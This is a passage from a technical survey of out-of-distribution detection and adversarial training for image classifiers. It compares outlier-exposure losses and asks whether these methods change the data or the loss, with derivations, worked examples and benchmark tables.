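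The measured gains are uneven. Wan and colleagues report FPR95 with ID inputs as the positive class, so it measures the share of outliers the detector misses. With a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, and CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, joint training cut this share from 54.8% to 46.1% on far-OOD inputs, but only from 30.7% to 30.1% on near-OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, the gains were about two percentage points. The large far-OOD gain also depended on the network. With a WideResNet, ordinary outlier exposure already missed only 36.3% of far-OOD inputs, and AOE lowered this to 35.0%.

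Part of AOE's benefit may come simply from avoiding the uniform target. In a control experiment, Wan and colleagues gave each outlier a random soft label, which carries no information about resemblance. This lowered the far-OOD figure on CIFAR-100 to 50.2%, a drop about half as large as AOE's, though the results varied so much between runs that the exact fraction means little. They also acknowledge that AOE helps less when the outliers resemble none of the classes, since its targets are then nearly uniform anyway.

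### Other losses for the same outliers

The uniform target is one choice among several. The alternatives differ in the output they reward, and each comes with its own score at test time:

| Loss | Output that training rewards on an outlier | Score at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform target | Equal probability for every class | Highest class probability |
| Extra class | High probability for "none of these" | Probability of the extra class |
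| Energy margins | Low logits overall, even if one class leads | Energy |
| Ranking loss | Lower likelihood than a familiar input | Likelihood |
| Feature subspaces | Features typical of outliers | Difference between two reconstruction errors |

**Extra class.** Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, add one output to the network and give every outlier the label $K+1$. Training then uses ordinary cross-entropy throughout:

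$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\big[-\ln p_y(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{aux}}}\big[-\ln p_{K+1}(x')\big]$$

An extra class for outliers has no $\lambda$ to tune, and the network can bring the loss on an outlier close to zero. The usual objection is that one class has to hold everything from airplanes to handwriting. It may capture only inputs in one direction of the network's feature space and miss outliers elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues found that reject classes performed less well than uniform targets, but Thulasidasan and colleagues found that the extra class usually did better. Adding an output to a trained classifier can also disturb what it has learned, so Shah restarted from a network pretrained on ImageNet instead of fine-tuning the leaf classifier.

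**Energy margins.** Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of (2.89, 0, 0) and (12.89, 10, 10) both give probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Liu and colleagues keep this information by using the energy,

$$E(x) = -\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

which is −3.0 for the smaller logits and −13.0 for the larger. Lower energy means more familiar. In one of their examples, an ordinary classifier gave a CIFAR-10 picture a confidence of 1.0 and a house number 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Their fine-tuning loss widens such gaps with two margins:

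$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{aux}}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

The training objective is the usual cross-entropy plus 0.1 times this loss. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. A familiar picture has an energy loss of $3^2 = 9$ if its energy is −20 and zero if its energy is −25. The school bus has a loss of 64 if its energy is −13 and zero if its energy is −3, even though "truck" has a probability of 0.90 in both cases. The energy loss therefore allows an outlier to resemble one class more than another, as long as the evidence for every class is weak.

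Suitable margins depend on the scale of a network's logits. Shah set the margins to the median energies that the original classifier gave to held-out leaves and held-out outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the energy loss, despite its different form, has an ideal solution equivalent to that of a binary classifier separating the training data from the auxiliary outliers.

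**Ranking loss.** Some detectors have no classes at all. A density model estimates how probable an input is under its training distribution, and a detector can flag whatever it finds improbable. This can go badly wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a density model for images, on CIFAR-10 and found that it rated house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 pictures. They fine-tuned it on pairs of one familiar input and one outlier:

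$$\max\big(0,\; n_{\text{pixels}} + \mathrm{NLL}(x_{\text{in}}) - \mathrm{NLL}(x_{\text{out}})\big)$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is higher for less probable inputs. The loss reaches zero once the outlier's NLL exceeds that of the familiar picture by one unit per pixel, or 1,024 units for a CIFAR-sized picture. The loss depends only on this difference, so it doesn't set a fixed likelihood for either picture. The AUROC on house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%.

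**Feature subspaces.** These losses all act on the network's final outputs. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the outlier loss to the features in the layer before the logits. The method learns two low-dimensional subspaces, one that reconstructs the features of familiar inputs well and one that reconstructs those of outliers well. The loss also increases when the subspaces overlap or when the wrong subspace reconstructs an input too well. At test time, an input counts as unfamiliar if the outlier subspace reconstructs it relatively well.

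### Where the outliers come from

The simplest source of outliers is a large existing dataset. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, after removing every picture that appears in the CIFAR sets. For text classifiers, they used sentences from Wikipedia. Familiar pictures with added noise did not work as outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern and failed to detect new kinds of outliers. Text outliers also needed preparation, because the network could rely on superficial differences from the familiar text, which made it a weaker detector.

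Suitable outlier collections do not always exist. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults from the sound of industrial machines. Recordings of working machines are plentiful, but defects are rare and hard to record in wide variety. Scraped collections can also contain classes they should exclude, a problem that *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) addresses by treating the auxiliary set as a mixture of true outliers and ID data.

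Most random outliers soon become too easy for the network to learn much from. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) therefore mines harder ones before each pass through the data. It draws 400,000 candidates, scores them with the current network, which has an extra class, and sorts them from most to least familiar-looking. It then skips the first 50,000 for CIFAR-10, or 200,000 for CIFAR-100, and trains on the next 100,000. Like an adversarial perturbation, the selection depends on the current weights and has to be repeated. ATOM also adversarially perturbs the selected outliers, but mining works without this step. *POEM* (2022) similarly argues for choosing outliers carefully because the space of possible outliers is too large to sample efficiently at random.

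When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved for the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse for simple ones such as noise.

Several methods make new outliers from existing data. Shen and colleagues describe MixOE, which blends familiar pictures with outliers pixel by pixel, and DivOE, which perturbs outliers adversarially to make them more varied. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) addresses the concern that auxiliary outliers differ from those a deployed system will encounter. According to Wan and colleagues, its method searches for the worst case among distributions within a set distance of the auxiliary one. This search resembles the inner maximization in adversarial training, but it covers distributions of outliers instead of perturbations of one labelled picture.

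Generative models can produce outliers without a scraped collection. An early method trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) alongside the classifier to make images near the classifier's decision boundary. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10, where it raised the AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same network on real outliers raised the AUROC to 97.2%. However, Hendrycks and colleagues used the GAN method's default settings, while its developers had tuned it for each kind of outlier.

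Newer methods use diffusion models, which can turn a text prompt into a realistic picture, but it is hard to write a prompt for something just outside the known classes. Dream-OOD, which *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes, avoids this by learning representations of the familiar pictures in the diffusion model's text space, sampling new points there, and decoding them into pictures. *BOOD* (2025) likewise creates an outlier as a feature vector and puts it in the prompt in place of the class name, and the diffusion model then generates a picture from that prompt.

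**Unlabelled deployment data.** A deployed classifier receives a stream of inputs that probably includes the kinds of outlier it needs to detect. The trouble is that most of the stream is familiar and nobody has labelled which part is which. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, model it as a mixture in which a share $\pi$ of the inputs are outliers:

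$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

Ordinary outlier exposure would push every input in this mixture toward a uniform prediction. With $\pi = 0.1$, nine tenths of the "outliers" would be pictures of known classes, which the labelled batch trains the network to classify confidently. Katz-Samuels and colleagues avoid this conflict with WOODS, a method that minimises the share of the mixture that the detector accepts as familiar. The detector may reject only a small share of the labelled training pictures, 5% in their experiments, and the classification loss must stay below a set limit.

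If 1,000 unlabelled inputs contain 900 familiar ones and 100 outliers, a detector that keeps to the 5% limit can reject only about 45 of the familiar ones. To reject many more inputs than that, it has to reject outliers, and it can learn to do so without being told which inputs they are. In practice, WOODS replaces these counts with smooth losses based on the energy and raises the penalty for breaking a constraint during training.

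With CIFAR-100 and a mixture containing 10% outliers, outlier exposure missed 18.9% of test outliers on average and WOODS missed 11.5%, with both detectors accepting 95% of familiar inputs. Classification accuracy was 76.0% before either method was applied, 71.7% with outlier exposure and 74.8% with WOODS. The setting was favourable because the outliers in each mixture came from the same dataset as the test outliers. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) uses the same design. This design suits a system whose outliers stay much the same over time, but it doesn't show that the detector would recognise a new kind of outlier.

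Katz-Samuels and colleagues also used random web pictures as the outliers in the mixture and varied their share. When outliers made up only 5% of the mixture, outlier exposure missed 75.3% of other pictures from the same web collection, and WOODS missed 62.5%. When the auxiliary set contained only outliers, outlier exposure missed 44.3% and WOODS missed 45.6%. With that pure set, outlier exposure was clearly better on house numbers, which neither method had trained on, missing 46.5% compared with 62.1% for WOODS. WOODS is therefore useful mainly when clean outliers are unavailable. It can also be harder to train, and Shah found instabilities on the leaf photographs.

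## Is one method a change of data and the other a change of loss?

Adversarial training is often described as a change to the training set. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call it "a data augmentation method" that replaces clean images with attacked ones. They put TRADES in a separate group of methods that regularise the loss. By the same reasoning, outlier exposure counts as a change of loss, because its formula has an extra term weighted by $\lambda$.

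We can test this contrast by trying to write adversarial training as a change of loss and outlier exposure as a change of data. If the objective stays the same, then "data" and "loss" describe how the method is written, and the distinction is of little use to a practitioner.

### Added examples are an added term

Suppose a training set has $n$ pictures with average loss $L_{\text{in}}$, and someone adds $m$ more with average loss $L_{\text{add}}$. The average over the enlarged set is

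$$\frac{n L_{\text{in}} + m L_{\text{add}}}{n+m} = \frac{n}{n+m}\Big(L_{\text{in}} + \frac{m}{n}\,L_{\text{add}}\Big)$$

The fraction in front is a constant, so it does not affect which network weights give the lowest loss. The rest is the old loss plus a new term with weight $\lambda = m/n$. Adding 25,000 pictures to the 50,000 of CIFAR-10 is therefore the same as adding a loss term with $\lambda = 0.5$. To get a different weight, the trainer can count each added picture as more or less than one. Outlier exposure on images usually uses 256 outliers for every 128 familiar pictures and $\lambda = 0.5$, so each outlier counts a quarter as much as a familiar picture.

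The half-and-half objective that Goodfellow and colleagues used for adversarial training is also the ordinary average loss over a set that contains every picture twice, once clean and once attacked. Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean copies, so their version replaces the data rather than adding to it. In both cases the attacked copies change whenever the weights change, so the equivalence holds for the dataset at each update, not for one dataset fixed in advance.

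A method that adds a term to the formula may therefore also change the data. Outlier exposure might still differ from ordinary augmentation in its training target, because an ordinary dataset gives each picture one label, and no single label means "equally cat, dog and truck".

### Outlier exposure as training on random labels

Random labels get around this. Give an outlier $x'$ a label drawn at random, with each of the $K$ classes equally likely, and apply ordinary cross-entropy. The expected loss is

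$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{uniform}}\big[-\ln p_y(x')\big] = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\big(-\ln p_k(x')\big) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}$$

This is exactly the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. The network gave the school bus a probability of 0.90 for "truck" and 0.05 each for "cat" and "dog", so the loss is 0.11 if the random label is "truck" and 3.00 if it is "cat" or "dog". The average is 2.03, the same as the outlier loss calculated earlier.

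To avoid the randomness, a trainer can enter each outlier $K$ times, once under each label, and give each copy a weight of $1/K$. The bus then appears in the training set as a cat, a dog and a truck. Basic outlier exposure needs no special loss with this dataset.

In *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021) trained networks on randomly labelled outliers to stop the networks from memorising wrong labels in their ordinary training data. Their method draws a new label for every outlier in each pass, and they prove that the expected gradient equals that of outlier exposure.

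Redrawing the labels matters because a large network can memorise fixed ones. If a bus keeps the label "cat" throughout training, the network can become confident that this bus is a cat, which is the opposite of the intended effect. Memorising gets harder as the number of outliers grows. Accordingly, when Wei and colleagues kept the random labels fixed, a small set of outliers reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the harm faded as the set grew.

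Even with fresh labels, the individual updates differ a good deal from those of outlier exposure. On the school bus, the gradient on the truck logit is 0.90 when the label is "cat" or "dog" and −0.10 when it is "truck", so one update in three pushes the truck logit up. Only the average, 0.57, matches. Wei and colleagues compared the two versions on CIFAR-10 after changing 40% of the training labels at random:

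| Training | Accuracy | Outliers missed when accepting 95% of familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 77.9% | 92.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 78.1% | 24.9% |
| Outliers with redrawn random labels | 86.3% | 13.4% |

They attribute the gap to gradient noise, which seems to keep the network from fitting the wrong labels. That benefit may well be smaller when the training labels are clean. Still, the table shows that two procedures with the same objective on average can produce noticeably different networks.

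### Adversarial training without adversarial examples

The translation from data to loss is older than adversarial training. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered networks trained on inputs with a little random noise, drawn afresh each time. On the face of it, nothing could be more plainly a change of data. Take the smallest possible model, which multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w$ and has to match a target $t$. If the noise $\xi$ has mean zero and variance $\eta^2$, the expected squared error is

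$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\tfrac12\big(w(x+\xi)-t\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac12(wx-t)^2 + \tfrac12\eta^2 w^2$$

The noise becomes a penalty on large weights, and the right-hand side uses the clean input. For a neural network, Bishop expanded the error for small noise and again found the clean error plus a penalty. The penalty at first includes second derivatives of the network, which can make it negative without limit. To the order of the approximation, these terms vanish at the minimum, leaving half of $\eta^2$ times the sum of the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Penalising steep changes in a function this way is called Tikhonov regularisation. When the noise is small, a trainer could minimise the penalised error directly instead of adding noise.

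Adversarial training picks the worst perturbation instead of averaging over random ones, and for a linear classifier the translation is exact at any budget. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it for logistic regression. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The margin $y(w\cdot x + b)$ is positive when the classifier is right, and the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, falls as the margin grows. The attacker therefore wants the margin as low as possible. Changing the $i$-th input value by at most $\epsilon$ can lower the margin by at most $\epsilon|w_i|$, and the attacker can achieve this for every value at once by moving each against the sign of its weight (or with it, when $y=-1$). The total reduction is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm $\|w\|_1$:

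$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)}\big) = \ln\!\big(1+e^{-(y(w\cdot x+b)-\epsilon\|w\|_1)}\big)$$

(The formula printed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* multiplies the penalty by $y$ as well, which gives the right sign only for the positive class.)

Take $w=(2,-1)$, $x=(0.3,\,0.2)$, $y=+1$, $b=0$ and $\epsilon=0.2$. On the clean input the margin is $2\times0.3-0.2=0.4$ and the loss is 0.51. There are two ways to get the loss under attack:

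- **Change the input.** The worst perturbation is $(-0.2,\,+0.2)$, which moves the input to $(0.1,\,0.4)$. The margin there is $0.2-0.4=-0.2$, and the loss is 0.80.
- **Change the loss.** The L1 norm of $w$ is 3, so the penalty is $0.2\times3=0.6$. Subtracting it from the clean margin gives $0.4-0.6=-0.2$, and the loss is again 0.80.

The loss version keeps $(0.3,\,0.2)$ in the training set and doesn't require constructing an adversarial example. For this model, whether adversarial training changes the data depends on the implementation, even though both implementations train the same classifier.

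The same numbers also show how random noise differs from an attack. If each input value moves up or down by 0.2 at random, the four possible margins are 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. Only the last comes from the attack, and the average loss over all four is 0.54, barely above the clean loss of 0.51.

Where the penalty is applied also matters. Ordinary L1 weight decay adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss, so the penalty is the same for every input. Adversarial training puts the penalty inside the logistic function, where its effect fades once the classifier has a comfortable margin. With the weights above and a clean margin of 5, the attack raises the loss by less than 0.01, whereas weight decay with a coefficient of 0.2 would still add 0.6. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the practical effect on handwritten digits. Adversarial training worked well with a budget of 0.25, but L1 weight decay on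 the network's first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and the network got stuck at more than 5% error on the training set.

### How far this carries over to deep networks

A deep network is not linear, but over a short enough distance its loss nearly is. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use this to extend the result. To a first approximation, the worst perturbation raises the loss by the budget times the size of the loss gradient:

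$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)\|_1$$

Training on equal parts of clean and attacked pictures then amounts to penalising the L1 norm of the gradient with weight $\epsilon/2$. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the penalty uses the Euclidean length of the gradient instead. Double backpropagation already used that version in 1991, to improve accuracy on new data rather than to defend against attackers.

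The linear example still tests the approximation, because the logistic loss is curved even though the classifier is linear. At a budget of 0.2, the formula predicts a loss of 0.75, and the true loss is 0.80. At a budget of 0.02, it predicts an increase in loss of 0.0241, and the true increase is 0.0245.

The adversarial penalty is proportional to $\epsilon$, while the penalty Bishop derived for random noise is proportional to the square of the noise level. If both perturbations become ten times smaller, the adversarial penalty becomes about ten times smaller and the noise penalty a hundred times smaller. This difference may explain why adding noise does so little against attacks.

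The equivalence between gradient penalties and adversarial augmentation is exact for linear classifiers, good at small budgets, and unreliable at larger ones. In experiments, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the two methods corresponded closely and that a gradient penalty gave some protection against multi-step attacks. But a penalty on the gradient at the clean picture constrains the slope only at that point. In the catastrophic overfitting that Teymourian and colleagues studied at 8/255, the loss inside the ball was far from linear. At such budgets, a first-order penalty cannot fully replace PGD training.

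### TRADES and the moving target

So far each added picture has had a label that the trainer could write down before training, even if it was a random one. In TRADES, the target for an attacked picture is the network's own prediction on the clean picture. The divergence that TRADES penalises splits into two parts. With $p$ for the clean prediction and $q$ for the attacked one,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q) = \Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln q_k\Big) - \Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big)$$

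The first bracket is a cross-entropy with $p$ as a soft label, so it looks like the loss on one more added example. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the clean input and 0.6 on the attacked one, the first bracket is 0.551 and the second is 0.325. Their difference is the 0.226 found earlier.

In TRADES, the network can close the gap by becoming less confident on the clean picture. It could not do this if the trainer froze $p$ and stored it as a label, so no dataset with fixed labels can reproduce this moving target. AOE also has a moving target, because it softens the network's own prediction on an outlier.

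So the target in TRADES gives Ma and colleagues some reason to separate the method from data augmentation. Its inputs, however, are still attacked pictures, as in standard adversarial training.

Is it better to penalise inconsistency or to add labelled copies? Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, studied this for ordinary augmentations such as crops and colour changes. Their clearest result is for linear regression with $N$ examples, $d$ input dimensions and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, where the augmentation disturbs $d_{\text{aug}}$ dimensions that have no bearing on the label. The expected excess error is

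$$\underbrace{\frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N}}_{\text{consistency penalty}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}}+d')\,\sigma^2}{N}}_{\text{labelled copies}}$$

where $d'$ lies between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$ and depends on the augmentation. With 50 examples, 30 dimensions, a noise variance of 1 and 20 disturbed dimensions, the consistency penalty gives 0.2, while labelled copies give something between 0.2 and 0.6. A strict consistency penalty forces the model to ignore the disturbed dimensions, which leaves only ten weights to estimate. Labelled copies merely make it costly to use those dimensions, and every copy repeats whatever error was in the original label.

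On CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labelled pictures, a consistency penalty with a well-chosen weight did slightly better than training on labelled augmented copies, with 70.6% accuracy against 69.4%. When the weight was too small or too large, the penalty did slightly worse than the copies, at about 68.6%. The gap was widest when each picture had only one augmented version (70.1% with the penalty, 67.9% with copies), which fits the theory that consistency makes better use of few examples.

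The advantage reversed when Yang and colleagues applied ten random transformations in a row, with 69.0% for consistency and 69.7% for labelled copies. They suspect that such heavy distortion changes what the picture shows, so the penalty forces predictions to agree when they should not. Their theory for augmentations that alter labels favours consistency, but only if the penalty has the best possible weight, and they kept the weight at 10 in this test.

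This is only loosely analogous to the choice between TRADES and standard adversarial training, so it is not a strong argument for TRADES. The theorem requires perturbations that leave the correct output unchanged, but an attack on a linear model pushes the input along the dimensions that determine the output. The experiments also involved no attacker. At most, the results make it plausible that a consistency target and a label target behave differently even on identical inputs.

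### Energy and the size of the logits

Energy fine-tuning is hard to rewrite as a change of data for a different reason: it depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged, whatever label the picture has and however the trainer drew it. In the gradient on the school bus, the 0.57 for "truck" and the −0.28 for each of the other classes sum to zero, apart from rounding, and the same would happen with any other label. An energy loss also moves the sum of the logits, and no relabelling of the outliers can reproduce that as long as the network keeps the same $K$ outputs and the same cross-entropy.

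The objectives are nevertheless close relatives, as becomes clear from asking what each would learn with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues answer this in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Write $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ for the probability that an input $x$ comes from the familiar data and not from the auxiliary outliers. With outlier exposure, the ideal prediction for class $k$ is

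$$p^*(k\mid x) = p(\text{in}\mid x)\;p(k\mid x,\text{in}) + \frac{1-p(\text{in}\mid x)}{K}$$

In the random-label version, a share $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ of the inputs that look like $x$ have real labels, and the rest have labels drawn at random. The best prediction is therefore an average of the real-label and random-label distributions, weighted by their shares.

A detector that thresholds the highest of these probabilities can give the same score to an input whose class is uncertain and an input that may not be familiar. A blurry picture that certainly comes from the familiar data, but has class probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, scores 0.60. An input that has only a 40% chance of being familiar, but would certainly be a truck if it were, also scores $0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.60$. An ideal extra class would distinguish the two, with a probability of 0 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Ideal energies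 would too, at −23 and −12.2 with the margins used for CIFAR-10.

Outlier exposure would lose information here if the outliers at test time came from the same source as those in training. When they come from elsewhere, the estimate of $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ is less trustworthy, and the classifier's uncertainty among the ordinary classes becomes useful. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with an extra class and scored it in two ways, so the training data and the loss were the same for both. Scoring by the probability of the extra class missed 2.4% of house numbers and 72.0% of CIFAR-100 pictures. Scoring by the highest probability among the ordinary classes missed 7.5% and 55.2%.

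They also trained the main objectives with the same architecture and the same auxiliary photographs. These are the shares of outliers missed, averaged over several test sets, when the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs:

| Objective and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, highest probability | 53.0% | 67.6% |
| Outlier exposure, highest probability | 15.2% | 35.0% |
| Energy fine-tuning, energy | 18.6% | 35.9% |
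| Extra class, its own probability | 18.8% | 31.1% |
| Extra class, highest ordinary probability | 16.5% | 33.3% |

Adding outliers makes a very large difference. The choice of objective makes a small difference, and which objective does better depends on the dataset. The energy rows are slightly less comparable than the others because the energy network had only ten passes of fine-tuning with outliers, while the other networks trained with outliers from the start.

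### The same 1,600 outliers on apple leaves

The experiment by Shah, published in May 2026, points the other way. The classifier sorts photographs of apple leaves into five classes, four diseases and "healthy", and all the objectives that needed clean outliers used the same 1,600 pictures. The test outliers were flowers, cars and textures, none of which appeared in training. The figures are AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1:

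| Training | Flowers | Cars | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax | 0.415 | 0.482 | 0.775 |
| No outliers, separate yes-or-no outputs | 0.794 | 0.751 | 0.844 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.826 | 0.873 | 0.933 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.952 | 0.938 | 0.942 |
| Extra class | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last three rows are far apart on flowers, which suggests that outlier exposure is not only a matter of data. The second row replaces softmax with five independent yes-or-no outputs, each with its own binary loss. This method used no outliers and came within about 0.03 of outlier exposure on flowers. With separate outputs, every class can receive a low score at once, which softmax does not allow.

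The network with the extra class, which achieved the near-perfect result, differed from the others in more than its objective. It started again from weights trained on ImageNet, whereas outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning started from the finished leaf classifier. It also used the binary losses of the second row, which were a big improvement by themselves. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

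Shah sets the extra class aside as an approximate upper bound because it was trained with labelled outliers. This reason is unconvincing, since outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same pictures, also identified as outliers, and the test sets were new to all three methods. The different starting point would be a better reason for caution.

The study also covers only one classification task and reports no repeated runs or error bars. Its AUROC for the softmax baseline on flowers is 0.415 in the results table but 0.58 in the discussion, so even the baseline is uncertain. These flaws don't make the 0.13 gap between outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning likely to be an accident, since the two methods shared a starting point, but they do make the exact ranking a weak guide to other problems.

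The result for the extra class conflicts with the 2018 finding of Hendrycks and colleagues that reject classes did worse than uniform targets, though they gave no figures. In the more controlled experiments of Bitterwolf and colleagues, the two performed almost equally well. The extra class is probably a sound objective whose success depends on how the network starts, how long it trains and which score the detector uses. These details may matter more here, with only 1,600 outliers and a short fine-tuning run, than with the much larger auxiliary sets used for CIFAR.

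### Inputs, targets and penalties

"Data or loss" conflates three decisions that a designer can make separately: which inputs to add, what the model should output for them, and how to penalise a wrong output.

| Method | Input | Target | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise | Familiar picture plus random noise | Original label | Squared error or cross-entropy |
| Standard adversarial training | Familiar picture, attacked | Original label | Cross-entropy |
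| TRADES | Familiar picture, attacked | Prediction on the clean picture | Divergence between the two predictions |
| Outlier exposure | Auxiliary outlier | Equal probabilities | Cross-entropy |
| Extra class | Auxiliary outlier | "None of these" | Cross-entropy |
| Energy fine-tuning | Auxiliary outlier | Energy above a margin | Squared shortfall |

Standard adversarial training and basic outlier exposure use the same penalty but differ in both input and target. The usual contrast describes adversarial training only by its input and outlier exposure only by its target. The choice of input does not determine the target. ATOM, for example, trains on attacked outliers and assigns them to an extra class.

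## Which inputs does adversarial training help with?

Adversarial training helps most with the inputs it trains on, which are pictures of known classes altered within a fixed budget. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy on such inputs. In its CIFAR-10 table, an ordinarily trained network labels 94.8% of clean test pictures correctly and none under attack. The best entries in spring 2026 did far better:

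| Test set | Budget per pixel value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The ImageNet table leaves out a higher result. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images. It reached 71.0% at the same budget, so an attacker who may change each pixel value by at most 4/255 still defeats it on more than a quarter of the test images.

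### How far to trust a robust accuracy figure

A stronger attack can only lower measured robust accuracy, so RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that use different losses, one searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one uses no gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. In a demonstration on 50 pictures, Croce and colleagues measured 58% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 52% under only the two PGD versions from AutoAttack.

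AutoAttack can still miss weaknesses that an attack designed for a particular defence would find. Several entries in the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10, and one in the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, take an adversarially trained network and add a component to it. In each case the component seems to help until someone adapts the attack:

| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, adapted attack |
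|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 record holder | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, another CIFAR-10 network | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's features, which also removes gradient information that the attack needs. An adapted attack therefore uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. For the Neural ODE block, the attack only had to include perturbations computed on the original network. Under these attacks, all four networks were slightly less robust with the added component than without it.

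Adversarially trained networks without such additions hold up much better. A newer attack lowered the CIFAR-100 record from 42.67% to 42.66%, and extra attacks lowered several older CIFAR-10 entries by about a tenth of a percentage point or less. This is partly because RobustBench accepts only defences that generally have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation loop for each input. It has these rules because defences that break them often just make gradients harder to follow.

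### More data or a different objective?

There are two ways to improve on basic adversarial training without changing the network: train on more pictures, or change what the training minimises. RobustBench contains enough entries with matching architectures for a rough comparison. All the networks below are WideResNet-70-16, a large image network, and the figures are robust accuracy at 8/255:

| Additional training pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
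|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 30.0% |
| Extra real photographs | 65.9% | 36.9% |
| 1 million synthetic | 64.2% | 34.6% |
| 50 million synthetic, better generator | 70.7% | 42.7% |

The first two rows come from one study and give the cleanest estimate, a gain of 7 to 9 points from real photographs. The other rows also reflect changes in the training recipe. The synthetic pictures come from diffusion models, and their quality matters as well as their number. On the smaller WideResNet-28-10, one million pictures from an early diffusion model gave 60.7% on CIFAR-10 and a hundred million gave 63.4%, while twenty million from a better model gave 67.3%.

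Changing the objective adds much less when the data are the same. Three WideResNet-28-10 entries that each use one million synthetic images but different training methods, one of them HAT, score 60.7%, 61.0% and 61.0%. With twenty million better images, revising the Kullback-Leibler term in the loss raised robust accuracy from 67.3% to 67.7%. A similar change raised it from 38.8% to 39.2% on CIFAR-100.

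The objective seems to matter more when there is no extra training data. Without extra data, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights as well as to the picture, reached 56.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES entry with the same architecture. With extra data, AWP reached 60.0%, compared with 59.5% for an earlier entry without AWP. Other training details differ too, but the pattern would make sense if a better objective and more data both reduce overfitting.

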